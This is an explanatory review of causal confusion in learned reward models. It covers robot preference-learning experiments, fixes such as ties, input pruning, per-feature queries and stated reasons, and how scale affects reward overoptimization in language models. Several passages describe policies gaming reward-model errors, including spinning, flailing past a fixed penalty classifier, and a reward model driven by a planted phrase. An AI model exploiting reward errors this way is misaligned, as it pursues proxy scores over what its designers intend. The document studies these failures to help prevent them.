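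A tie can have much more influence than an ordinary comparison. If the model scores the two options $m$ apart, the tie pulls that gap towards zero with strength

$$\tfrac12\tanh\left(\tfrac m2\right).$$

At a gap of 5, the strength is 0.49, about seventy times that of an ordinary pair the model already orders correctly by the same gap. In the invented Reacher reward with a small bonus for speed, a folded arm at rest and one spinning fast have the same true return, but their learned returns differ by 100. Labeling the two as tied would push strongly against the bonus.

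The formula also shows that a tie is wasted if the model already gives both options the same score, because the strength is then zero. Moya and colleagues therefore prefer ties with large score gaps, and selecting ties this way reduced spurious reliance about as much as selecting more ties at random. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) similarly recommends pairs that differ in only one underlying factor. Both methods require someone to know or guess which factor to vary. For the robots, someone would have to suspect that speed is the problem before recording two runs with equal true returns and different speeds.

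New labels may not always be necessary. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) planted a false rule in a task where a model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training data, four of the foods always came from one category, such as fruit, so "not a fruit" always identified the right answer. On other categories, a reward model trained only on these labels often did no better than chance. A method that also used unlabelled examples from those categories learned the correct rule. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether a policy could still exploit the reward.

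### A penalty for leaving the data

The other remedy leaves the reward model's errors in place and discourages the policy from reaching them. Tien and colleagues used the classifier from their measurements of distribution shift, which tells an earlier policy's behaviour from the recordings. With $c(x)$ for its output, the new policy's reward was

$$\hat r(x)-\lambda\,c(x),$$

so it lost reward for state–action pairs that looked more like the earlier policy's behaviour than like the recordings. They tried five values of the penalty weight $\lambda$: 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The first is no penalty at all. None of the others improved the policy, and Tien and colleagues report that performance and misidentification became even worse.

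They explain that the classifier gave the policy something else to exploit. They trained the classifier beforehand, using only the recordings and the earlier policy's behaviour, and did not update it. For behaviour absent from both, its output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and if that output is very negative, the penalty becomes a bonus.

An invented example has three behaviours. The recordings contain reaching, the earlier policy learned to spin, and neither source contains flailing.

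| Behaviour | Learned reward | Classifier output | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target | 0 | −3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| Spinning | 2 | 4 | 1.96 | 1.6 | −2 | −38 |
| Flailing | 1 | −5 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 6 | 51 |

The policy still spins when the penalty has a small weight, and a larger weight makes it flail instead, because the classifier wrongly classifies flailing as recorded behaviour. Reaching is not the best choice at any weight. If the classifier had given flailing an output of −1, any weight above 0.5 would have worked, so the failure comes from the classifier's error rather than from using a penalty.

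A classifier trained alongside the policy would be harder to exploit. When the policy started to flail, the classifier would train on examples of flailing, and its output for them would rise. The policy would then maximise approximately its average learned reward minus $\lambda$ times its true divergence from the data, which is very large for any behaviour absent from the data. Tien and colleagues did not test this version, but they suspect that other ways of including such a penalty could succeed.

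Methods that start from a sensible policy can avoid the classifier. The penalty that Luo and colleagues analysed compares the new policy's action probabilities with those of the starting policy, and a program can calculate both exactly. The robots in the main experiment learned from scratch, so they had no starting policy to stay near, but one could train one to imitate the best recordings.

*PAWS* (2026) avoids part of the shift by updating the policy directly on the recorded segments instead of on rewards for single steps. Pessimistic methods change the reward, giving low scores where the data provide little support. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies this idea to language models trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

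Pessimism should help most when the bad behaviour is clearly unlike the data, such as an arm spinning ten times faster than in any recording. Spurious features are harder to handle because each input can be familiar even when the combination is new. For example, an agent that stands still in the middle of the grid is in a cell that appears often in the recordings, and the water in its glass is as calm as in any successful run. A method that checks each input separately would not detect anything unusual, and a classifier might not either.

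Staying near the data also has drawbacks. Brown and colleagues' running robots travelled much further than the best recording, and a strict penalty for leaving the data would have prevented this. Staying close can also hide a bad reward without correcting it. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids D4RL, a popular collection of recorded runs, because Shin, Dragan and Brown had shown that policies can achieve high returns on it even with incorrect rewards. If the recordings are good enough, a policy that stays close to them will do well whatever the reward model has learned, so its success is not evidence that the reward is right.

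## Whether telling the model what matters cures it

In most of these experiments, the judge picks one run over another without explaining why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* traces causal confusion to this format, arguing that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information and so can't show which feature decided it. In its example, a robot must pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model that rewards redness ranks every pair correctly, but it would score a small red box above a large blue one.

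The limit is real, but a shortage of bits doesn't explain the failures in the main robot experiment. Its 52,326 error-free labels all follow from one ranking of 324 trajectories. There are 324! possible rankings, so together the labels can carry up to

$$\log_2(324!)\approx 2{,}240\text{ bits},$$

or about 0.04 bits each. Marking each of Reacher's 13 inputs as relevant or irrelevant takes only 13 bits.

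It matters more whether the answer helps distinguish between the possible rewards. In the example, a reward for size and a reward for redness predict the same label for every pair of boxes, so even a million such labels would not help to choose between them. One comparison of a large blue box with a small red one would settle the question, and so would the words "because it's larger". A stated reason can therefore replace a missing comparison.

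### Pruning inputs automatically

Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) use only ordinary preference comparisons in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*. They assume that most inputs are irrelevant, and their algorithm, R2N ("robust to noise"), learns which ones during training. Tien and colleagues did something similar by hand when they removed Reacher's distractors.

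R2N starts by deleting a random 80% of the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward network. After every 100 weight updates, it deletes the 20% of the remaining connections with the smallest weights, then adds the same number elsewhere, choosing the places where a new connection would reduce the loss fastest. It applies the same procedure to the input layers of the networks that learn the policy.

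Let $x_i$ be an input and $\delta_j$ the slope of the loss with respect to the total signal entering unit $j$. The slope for the connection from $x_i$ to unit $j$ is the average of $x_i\delta_j$ over a batch. If $x_i$ is random noise, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the input seldom gains connections. The products don't cancel if $x_i$ is correlated with the network's remaining errors. Many causal inputs are correlated with them, but an input that merely accompanies success can be too, like the calm water in the grid world from Chen and colleagues.

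To test R2N, Muslimani and colleagues added irrelevant inputs, drawn from a standard normal distribution, to five simulated tasks. Noise made up 90% of the inputs in three tasks and about 70% in the other two. A program labelled comparisons while the policy learned. The table shows true returns, averaged over 14 seeds, for PEBBLE, a standard method, with and without R2N.

| Task | Inputs without and with noise | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
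|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 5 / 51 | 400 | 660 | 717 |
| Walker-walk | 24 / 241 | 4,000 | 341 | 455 |
| Cheetah-run | 17 / 171 | 1,000 | 238 | 405 |
| Quadruped-walk | 68 / 260 | 4,000 | 185 | 309 |
| Humanoid-stand | 67 / 224 | 10,000 | 6 | 128 |

All five gains are statistically significant, and R2N also significantly improved two other methods on every task. However, in a separate Cheetah-run test with five seeds, R2N recovered only a little over a quarter of the performance lost to noise. PEBBLE scored 765 without noise and 238 with it, while R2N scored 385 with noise.

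Much of this benefit seems to come from pruning the policy's networks rather than the reward model. Pruning only the reward model raised the Cheetah-run return from 238 to 265, which is within the uncertainty of the averages, while pruning only the policy's networks raised it to 327. Choosing the connections well mattered less in Cheetah-run than in Humanoid-stand. In Cheetah-run, a version with fixed random connections, which can't move towards relevant inputs, reached 377, though it learned more slowly than R2N. In Humanoid-stand, the version with fixed connections reached 81, compared with 155 for R2N.

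In a harder test, Muslimani and colleagues made each noise input imitate a real one. They recorded a trained agent, measured how often each real input took each value, and drew the noise from those distributions. In Cheetah-run with 4,000 comparisons, R2N's return fell to 220, about half its return with ordinary noise but still well above PEBBLE's 94. In Walker-walk, R2N did no better than PEBBLE, even with 10,000 comparisons.

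Even the imitations differ from the dangerous distractors in Reacher. They have the same range of values as real inputs but vary independently of what the robot does, so they have no lasting correlation with success that the policy could exploit. R2N might also keep a dangerous input, because it scores a connection by the size of its weight without accounting for how far the input can vary. The Reacher model's weight on joint speed was small, but joint speed still dominated the reward once the arm spun fast.

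### Asking about one feature at a time

People can supply the distinction that R2N has to infer. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) study a game about choosing mushrooms. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour and smell, and each feature has three possible values. They ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer overall, and which they prefer on each feature. They also ask people to describe which features mattered.

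The feature answers add a second Bradley–Terry loss, which uses the reward for a single feature instead of the total reward. The final loss weights whole-mushroom and single-feature comparisons equally. Peng and colleagues use the descriptions to create more comparisons. They assume that any feature a person leaves out was irrelevant to that choice, so they swap its values between the two mushrooms and keep the label. With $k$ unmentioned features, one description can yield up to $2^k-1$ extra comparisons, or 31 if the person mentions only one feature out of six.

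The swaps remove the incentive to reward an irrelevant feature. Suppose that under the current model the winner leads by $a$ on the features the person mentioned and by $b$ on the others. The original pair and the pair with all the other features swapped together contribute

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(a+b)}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{-(a-b)}\right)$$

to the loss. For any fixed $a$, this sum is lowest at $b=0$. With $a=1$, it is 0.82 at $b=1$ and 0.63 at $b=0$. Without the swapped pair, the loss would instead fall from 0.31 at $b=0$ to 0.13 at $b=1$, so training would favour the irrelevant features.

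In simulation, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than the standard method, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task with eight features, where GPT-4 turned people's written descriptions into a list of relevant features.

A study with 36 people gave similar results. Participants who compared every feature found describing their preferences harder than those who only compared mushrooms, and took longer. Those who also described the relevant features reported no significant extra difficulty, but with 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the descriptions took no extra effort. Participants also calculated scores from a reward function they had read instead of expressing their own tastes, so they knew exactly which features mattered, whereas people choosing between two robot runs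 may not.

The method requires a list of features in advance and a reward that is a weighted sum of them. Swapping features is easy when the input is a list of numbers. For example, one could exchange the joint speeds of two Reacher runs in the data without changing the true reward. Swapping is much harder with an image or a paragraph of text, and Peng and colleagues give toxicity as an example of a difficult feature. Their tasks also involve single choices instead of sequences of actions, so the results don't show what a policy would do with the learned reward.

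### A reason as a direction

ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, replaces the feature list with a short reason that the judge adds to a comparison, such as "because it avoids collisions". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and a description of the task into a vector $\theta$. An encoder, the only part that changes during training, turns each run into a vector $\phi$, and the run's reward is $\phi\cdot\theta$.

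ReCouPLe splits the run's vector into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

The reward splits the same way, into $\phi_\parallel\cdot\theta$ and $\phi_\perp\cdot\theta$. In an invented two-dimensional example, let $\psi=(1,0)$ and $\theta=(0.6,0.8)$. The preferred run has the vector $(1.5,3)$ and the other run has $(1,1)$.

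| Part of the reward | Preferred run | Other run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the reason | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Remainder | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The reward gap of 1.9 gives the preferred run an 87% chance of being chosen, so ordinary training would have little to correct. But most of that gap has nothing to do with the stated reason, which alone would give the run only a 57% chance.

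Write $\Delta_\parallel$ for the gap along the reason and $\Delta_\perp$ for the gap in the remainder. The *reason loss*, $\log(1+e^{-\Delta_\parallel})$, trains the reason to account for the label by itself. A second term discourages the remainder from accounting for it, and the two variants of ReCouPLe differ in this term. ReCouPLe-EC (equality constraint) adds $\Delta_\perp^2$, while ReCouPLe-IC (inequality constraint) adds

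$$\log\left(1+e^{-(\Delta_\parallel-\Delta_\perp)}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{-(\Delta_\parallel+\Delta_\perp)}\right).$$

A last term penalises the model when the part of the reward along the reason's direction exceeds a set share of the reward's total size, to stop the encoder from putting the whole reward into that direction.

The IC expression has the same form as the loss that swapping produces in Peng and colleagues' method, with $a=\Delta_\parallel$ and $b=\Delta_\perp$. ReCouPLe-IC in effect swaps everything the judge didn't mention, but inside the encoder's representation, so no one has to name or edit those features.

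EC and IC handle legitimate differences between runs in different ways. In the example, the EC term is 2.56 and the IC term is 1.68. If training raised the gap along the reason to 5 and left the remainder at 1.6, the IC term would fall to 0.03 but the EC term would stay at 2.56. EC therefore suits data in which one reason explains nearly every choice, while IC is a better fit when several things matter at once.

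### Tests with swapped colours

In the main test, a robot must handle the larger of two cubes on a simulated table. During training, the larger cube is always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in Place and Push. (One passage in the paper calls colour the causal feature and size the distractor, but the run with the larger cube is always labelled as preferred, so size is causal.) Each task has 1,000 comparisons between a run with the larger cube and a run with the smaller one, and the reason given for the preference is always that "the cube is larger".

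The experimenters then swapped the colours. The table gives accuracy on the swapped pairs, averaged over three seeds. A model that relied only on colour would score 0, while one that relied on size would score 1. The two models without reasons use ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The "added reason score" adapts Peng and colleagues' method. It trains $\phi\cdot\psi$ to be higher for the preferred run but doesn't restrict the remainder.

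| Training | Pick, 2 tasks | Place, 2 tasks | Pick, 4 tasks | Place, 4 tasks | Push, 4 tasks | Pull, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, each task alone | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.987 | 0.867 |
| No reasons, tasks together | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 0.840 | 1.000 | 0.907 |
| Added reason score | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.807 | 0.980 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 0.880 | 1.000 | 0.860 |
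| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.807 | 1.000 | 0.867 |

In the main result, the score on Pick rises from 0.540 for the plain model to 0.820 for ReCouPLe-EC. Some of that rise comes from training on a second task, which took the plain model to 0.600 without any reasons. With four tasks, the plain model averages 0.864 across all of them and ReCouPLe-EC averages 0.878, so the reasons add very little.

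On Pull, ReCouPLe-EC had the lowest accuracy, 0.860, slightly below the 0.867 of both ReCouPLe-IC and the plain single-task model. The added reason score did best, at 0.913, but this result is hard to interpret because the same model scored only 0.700 on Pull pairs with the original colours, where all the other models scored at least 0.99.

Reasons helped more when the model received camera images. On Pick with two tasks, the plain models scored 0.167, relying mostly on colour. ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.707 and ReCouPLe-IC scored 0.433. With four tasks, both variants scored 0.960 on Pick, compared with 0.533 for the plain model. The added reason score also did well there, at 0.807.

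Another image test tied the label to the background colour. In the Push task, the better runs had a blue background and the worse ones a grey background, and in Push-Wall the colours were reversed. The reasons varied from pair to pair. When the experimenters swapped the backgrounds, the plain model trained on both tasks scored 0.367 on Push and 0.227 on Push-Wall, while ReCouPLe-IC scored 0.793 and 0.900. ReCouPLe-EC scored somewhat lower, at 0.713 and 0.760, as one would expect when no single reason explains all the labels.

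### Where the improvement comes from

Every comparison in the cube tasks comes with the same reason, "the cube is larger", and nothing in ReCouPLe's losses connects that sentence's vector to the physical size of a cube. If large cubes were red in all the training data, the encoder could satisfy every loss by encoding redness along the direction of that vector.

The larger cube is red in Pick and blue in Place, so an encoder that placed redness along the shared direction would get Place wrong, while one that placed size there would get both tasks right. The plain multi-task model trains on the same reversal, but it can reward red in Pick and blue in Place because each task has its own vector $\theta$. ReCouPLe's second term penalizes such task-specific rules. The background test has the same reversal between its two tasks.

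These tests therefore show that a shared reason can help a model use contrary evidence from another task, but not that a reason can stop a model from relying on a correlation that holds in all of the data. Training ReCouPLe on Pick alone, with the larger cube always red, would test that.

The results without the second term support this account. With two tasks, removing the term lowered average accuracy on swapped pairs from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the plain model's 0.710. With four tasks, accuracy fell from 0.878 to 0.745. Training the model to predict the label from the reason does little if the model can still predict it from colour too.

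The method doesn't need a reason for every comparison. In the two-task test, ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy on Pick was 0.783 with reasons for only 25% of the pairs, compared with 0.820 with reasons for all of them. Its accuracy on Place was 0.940 in both cases. Accuracy on Pick rose to 0.867 when the reasons were worded using 16 paraphrases, including some that mentioned colour ("red cube is larger") and some negations ("smaller cube is not picked").

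More comparisons also helped ReCouPLe-EC, whose accuracy on swapped Pick pairs rose from 0.733 with 200 comparisons per task to 0.913 with 2,000. Between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons, the plain multi-task model improved on Pick from 0.600 to 0.693, the same gain as ReCouPLe-EC, and the model with the added reason score went from 0.620 to 0.760. These results don't support the paper's claim that the other methods soon reach a ceiling because more data reinforces their reliance on colour. On Place, however, the plain model did decline, from 0.820 to 0.767.

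### Reasons that are wrong or incomplete

A program wrote all the reasons in these experiments. In the cube tasks, it always named the right feature. In other simulated tasks, where the true reward is a sum of several parts, it sampled a reason according to how much each part favoured the winner. If three parts favoured the winner by 2, 1 and 0, it would cite them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This imitates a person who usually, but not always, names the main reason. In rare cases, the program can cite a part on which the winner did worse.

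Such a program needs the true reward, broken down into parts. A human judge might give a reason that sounds sensible but had no influence on the choice, or describe only what was easiest to notice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* acknowledges that reasons from people may be noisy or costly to collect and leaves tests on physical robots for later.

Under ReCouPLe-EC, an incomplete reason could lead the model to ignore a causal feature, even when the label is correct and the reason is true. Suppose a judge prefers one feeding run over another because the spoon reached the mouth and no food fell, but mentions only the spoon. The EC term then trains the model to give both runs the same reward for everything outside the stated reason, including whether food fell.

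The results with sampled reasons may show this drawback. On Push-Wall, with ordinary test pairs, the plain multi-task model scored 0.893, ReCouPLe-EC 0.843 and ReCouPLe-IC 0.823. The test had only 100 pairs, so the drop may be due to chance. On a task absent from training, the plain model did worst, scoring 0.547 compared with 0.663 for EC and 0.627 for IC.

Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards were also generally more successful than those trained on the plain model's. Across the models in one set of tasks, accuracy on shifted data correlated with policy success at 0.924. But these policies learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, which limits their ability to reach errors in the reward, whereas the policies in the main robot experiment could try anything the simulator allowed. A reward model may ignore joint speed throughout the recorded range, as the reasons require, and still reward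 a speed ten times higher.

### When a relevant feature has the wrong sign

Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features are causal, then either removing the other features or having the model learn from the answers. This would have helped in Reacher, but the feeding robot's reward model gave the wrong reward for a feature that was causal. It rewarded the signed difference between the spoon and the mouth even after the spoon had passed the mouth.

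A stated reason wouldn't correct that mistake on its own. If the judge says "the spoon is closer to the mouth", that is true of the winner in nearly every recorded pair decided by the spoon's position. In front of the face, closeness and the signed difference rise together, so ReCouPLe's encoder can place either one along the reason's direction. A second task in which the spoon approaches from the other side would separate them, just as the reversed colours separated size from colour, but the correction would then come from better coverage as much as from the reason.

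ReCouPLe also gets only an axis from the sentence, and must learn from the labels which direction along it is better. Replacing $\psi$ with $-\psi$ leaves $\phi_\parallel$ unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, so a reason and its exact opposite have the same effect on training. The method can still learn the right direction if the data contain evidence against the wrong one. For example, the Reacher model rewarded torque at the second joint, and a reason such as "it uses less force" might have corrected that if the judge could tell how much force the robot used.

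The feature questions from Peng and colleagues come closer to a cure because the answers include a direction. A person asked to compare the spoon's position in two recorded runs would still choose the one further forward, since both spoons are in front of the face. But a question about a single feature doesn't need a recording, so someone could ask whether the spoon should be at the mouth or 10 cm behind it. The answer would contradict the learned reward. The model would also have to represent a reward that rises and then falls, which the linear models in their experiments can't do with the signed difference alone.

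## Whether larger reward models are less prone to it

The feeding robot's reward model had enough capacity to represent a reward that peaks at the mouth, but it didn't learn one. A larger network might learn the right reward more easily, but it also has more ways of fitting the recordings with a wrong one.

In Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, the effect of enlarging the reward model depended on the task and the amount of data. Larger reward models have done better in experiments with language models, where a larger network has also learned more from its earlier training on text.

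### Larger networks for the robots

Besides the standard network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, Tien and colleagues trained networks with three or four hidden layers of 256 units each. They tuned the training settings for each network and data set.

| Task and data | Effect of larger reward models on the policy |
|---|---|
| Feeding, 52,326 comparisons | Steady improvement |
| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | Improvement at first, then a fall to below the smallest network's result |
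| Smallest data sets, 780 comparisons | Worse performance |
| Itch Scratching | Still no proper scratching |

The decline on the smallest data sets looks like ordinary overfitting. Validation accuracy tended to agree with the policy's performance in these experiments, so an engineer could have noticed this problem, unlike reward misidentification, before training a policy.

The EPIC distances, which measure how far the learned reward is from the true one, suggest a second problem. Tien and colleagues report them for two network sizes on one task, which the paper doesn't name. The correlations come from the same formula as in the hidden-food experiment.

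| Hidden layers | Distance, comparison data | Distance, policy's states | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 | 0.233 | 0.598 | 0.89 and 0.28 |
| 256, 256 and 256 | 0.210 | 0.707 | 0.91 and 0.00 |

The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the comparison data. But on the states that the policy reached, it had no correlation with the true reward, while the smaller network's reward still had a weak one. The extra capacity had apparently let the larger network fit the comparison data more closely.

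Part of the gap could come from which states the policies visited, as with the earlier EPIC results. The comparison also covers only one pair of networks.

Results are also mixed for the distance between the policies' behaviour and the comparison data. The table gives this distance as the symmetric KL divergence for a smaller and a larger network, with two comparisons for each task.

| Task | Smaller network | Larger network |
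|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Reacher | 22.2 | 88.9 |
| Feeding | 25.4 | 32.8 |
| Feeding | 4.7 | 9.9 |

The larger network's policy moved further from the data in three of four cases. The 4.7 is also the study's figure for Feeding in its other experiments. If it comes from the largest data set, the policy moved further away in the task where larger networks steadily helped. A better policy may also need to do things that the recordings don't show, so moving further isn't a fault in itself.

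In their October 2022 abstract, Tien and colleagues listed larger model capacity among the factors that can exacerbate causal confusion, along with distractors, noisy labels and partial observability. The final version's abstract omits capacity but keeps the other three. Even in the body of the October version, they concluded only that a larger reward model does not necessarily lead to a better policy. That weaker claim fits the evidence better, because on one of the tasks the policy improved steadily as the reward model grew.

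### How small these networks are

Even the largest of these networks is tiny by current standards. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ units has $(n+1)m$ weights, counting one constant for each unit. With Reacher's 13 inputs, the standard network therefore has

$$14\times128+129\times64+65=10{,}113$$

weights. Three layers of 256 units give 135,425, and four give 201,217. The experiment covers a twentyfold range of sizes, but a language model with 3 billion weights is about 15,000 times larger than the largest Reacher network.

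Even the smallest network in this range had ample capacity. The smallest data set ranks 40 trajectories, so its labels carry at most $\log_2(40!)\approx159$ bits of information. A network with 10,000 weights can fit those labels in many ways, and enlarging it adds more ways but no evidence about which is right.

The robots' networks also start from random weights, so a larger one begins with no more information about spoons or mouths than a smaller one. A reward model for text usually starts as a language model already trained on a large body of writing. A larger one has generally learned more from that writing, which might help it identify what makes an answer good, but the robot experiment can't test this.

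### A stronger reward model and a stronger policy

The effect of model size on reward learning depends on which model is larger. A larger reward model may represent the task better, but a larger or better-trained policy may be better at finding the reward model's errors.

Tien and colleagues contrast their work with *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), which studies when optimising a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants, leads agents to behave incorrectly. That setting has no learned reward model. If the designer fixes a proxy that rewards the wrong thing, giving the agent a larger network makes it better at maximising the proxy but leaves the proxy just as wrong. Results from such agents are therefore weak evidence about whether a larger *reward model* would make fewer mistakes.

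Language-model experiments have varied the two sizes separately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The gold model scored pairs of answers to written instructions, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised a language model against each one, and graded its answers with the gold model. The set-up resembles the robot study's, with the gold model in place of the true reward.

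The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. The reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and larger ones led to better gold scores. To describe the pattern, let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score was close to

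$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how quickly the score improves, and $\beta$ determines how soon the improvement ends. Setting the slope of this formula to zero gives the position of the peak, where

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every reward model, so the benefit of size appears in $\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 after a divergence of 7.4. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of 20. The policy can then move much further from its starting point before the score begins to fall, but it still falls eventually.

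A similar formula, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, fitted the results of best-of-$n$ sampling. Gao and colleagues proposed it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is some reason to trust the trend, at least within that set-up.

In this experiment, enlarging the policy rather than the reward model had little effect on overoptimization. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimize much faster. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it gave better answers to begin with. Training either policy for too long did more harm than making it larger.

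### Why size helped with text

The reward models that benefited from size also had plenty of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues found that four passes through the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass through four times as many raised it substantially. The robot results partly fit this pattern, since larger networks did worse with 780 comparisons, but in Feeding they did better with 52,326.

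Gao and colleagues also began training close to the behaviour in their comparison data. They collected pairs of answers from a policy and optimised a policy that already followed instructions, whereas the robots learned from scratch.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. If so, a held-out test would be much more useful for text than it was for the robots. But their reward models spanned a thousandfold range of sizes, which may make validation loss look more informative than it would be among similar models.

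Their gold standard is also limited, because the gold model and the models trained on its labels share an architecture and came from similar language models. The experiment measures how closely a reward model matches a larger reward model, so any fault they share counts as a success. For example, if the gold model gives high scores to long answers for no good reason, a reward model that does the same gets credit for it.

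It also doesn't show that causal confusion made the gold scores fall. Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each extra point of learned score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

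extra points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real. The share shrinks as the noise grows, but it never becomes negative, so the gold score would keep rising. Since it fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise is at work. A feature that goes with good answers only near the starting policy would produce such a fall, but their curves don't identify one.

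### How much the number of comparisons limits the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and more data. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the reward models trained on them had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

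$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The same form fitted all three sizes well.

The formula implies that the benefit of extra comparisons grows very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 35%. $K$ should grow in step with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify letting the policy move about 2.3 units of divergence further.

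The argument treats choosing an answer as picking from a set of random draws. Each comparison involves two answers, so $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers. Even someone who knew the true reward of each of those answers could do no better than pick the best one. If the rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ answers exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ in expectation. This limit applies to reward models of any size.

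This theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, so a reward model can't generalise from one answer to another. Real reward models are useful because they do generalise, through features such as accuracy or length, but causal confusion occurs when they use the wrong features. The theory therefore can't settle whether a larger model uses better ones. The good fit at three sizes doesn't settle this either, because the curve for a larger reward model could have the same shape and still lie higher.

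### Which features change the scores

To detect causal confusion in a text reward model, an experimenter has to change one feature of an answer without changing its quality. A correlation between length and score isn't enough, because longer answers may contain more of what the reader wanted.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) list length, formatting and agreement with the user among the features that reward models exploit. Their own evidence on length is correlational. When they grouped preferred answers to maths problems by length, ordinary reward models gave the longer answers markedly lower average scores. The models may be wrongly penalising length, or hard problems may need longer solutions, which the models may be less confident in. Adding a redundant line to a correct solution and scoring it again would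 distinguish these explanations.

Moya and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models often favour longer answers even when these are not more helpful, which is the opposite of the pattern in maths. If both patterns are real, the length preference a reward model learns depends on its training data, and a fixed penalty for length would make the maths models worse.

Yang and colleagues did intervene on a different feature, the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:". They started from a language model that they had also trained to use the phrase. In the training comparisons, they added it to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In testing, they added it to 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones, so it no longer indicated which was better.

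The phrase was a strong predictor of the preferred answer in the training data. If the experimenters added it to each answer independently, picking the answer with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would be right for 80% of the training pairs. The standard reward model trained on the original data was right for only 70.6% of its test pairs.

The same assumption gives a prediction for the altered test. Exactly one answer has the phrase in 42% of pairs, and there it favours the worse answer half the time. A model that always followed the phrase in those pairs, and kept its usual accuracy in the rest, would score

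$$0.42\times50\%+0.58\times70.6\%\approx61.9\%.$$

The standard model scored 59.2%, roughly what near-total reliance on the phrase would produce. This is clear evidence that a planted phrase can dominate a reward model's choices, even in a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), the term Yang and colleagues use, because a cheerful opening phrase doesn't endorse anyone's opinion. A closer test would keep the answer fixed, change the opinion the user states in the prompt, and check whether the score changes with it.

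In another controlled test, Moya and colleagues took pairs of answers in which the safer one was always preferred and inserted an emoji a different number of times into each. The safer answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in testing. In a second task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a random term determined which was better, while seven other fields, such as the building's age, were positively correlated with quality in training and negatively correlated with it in testing.

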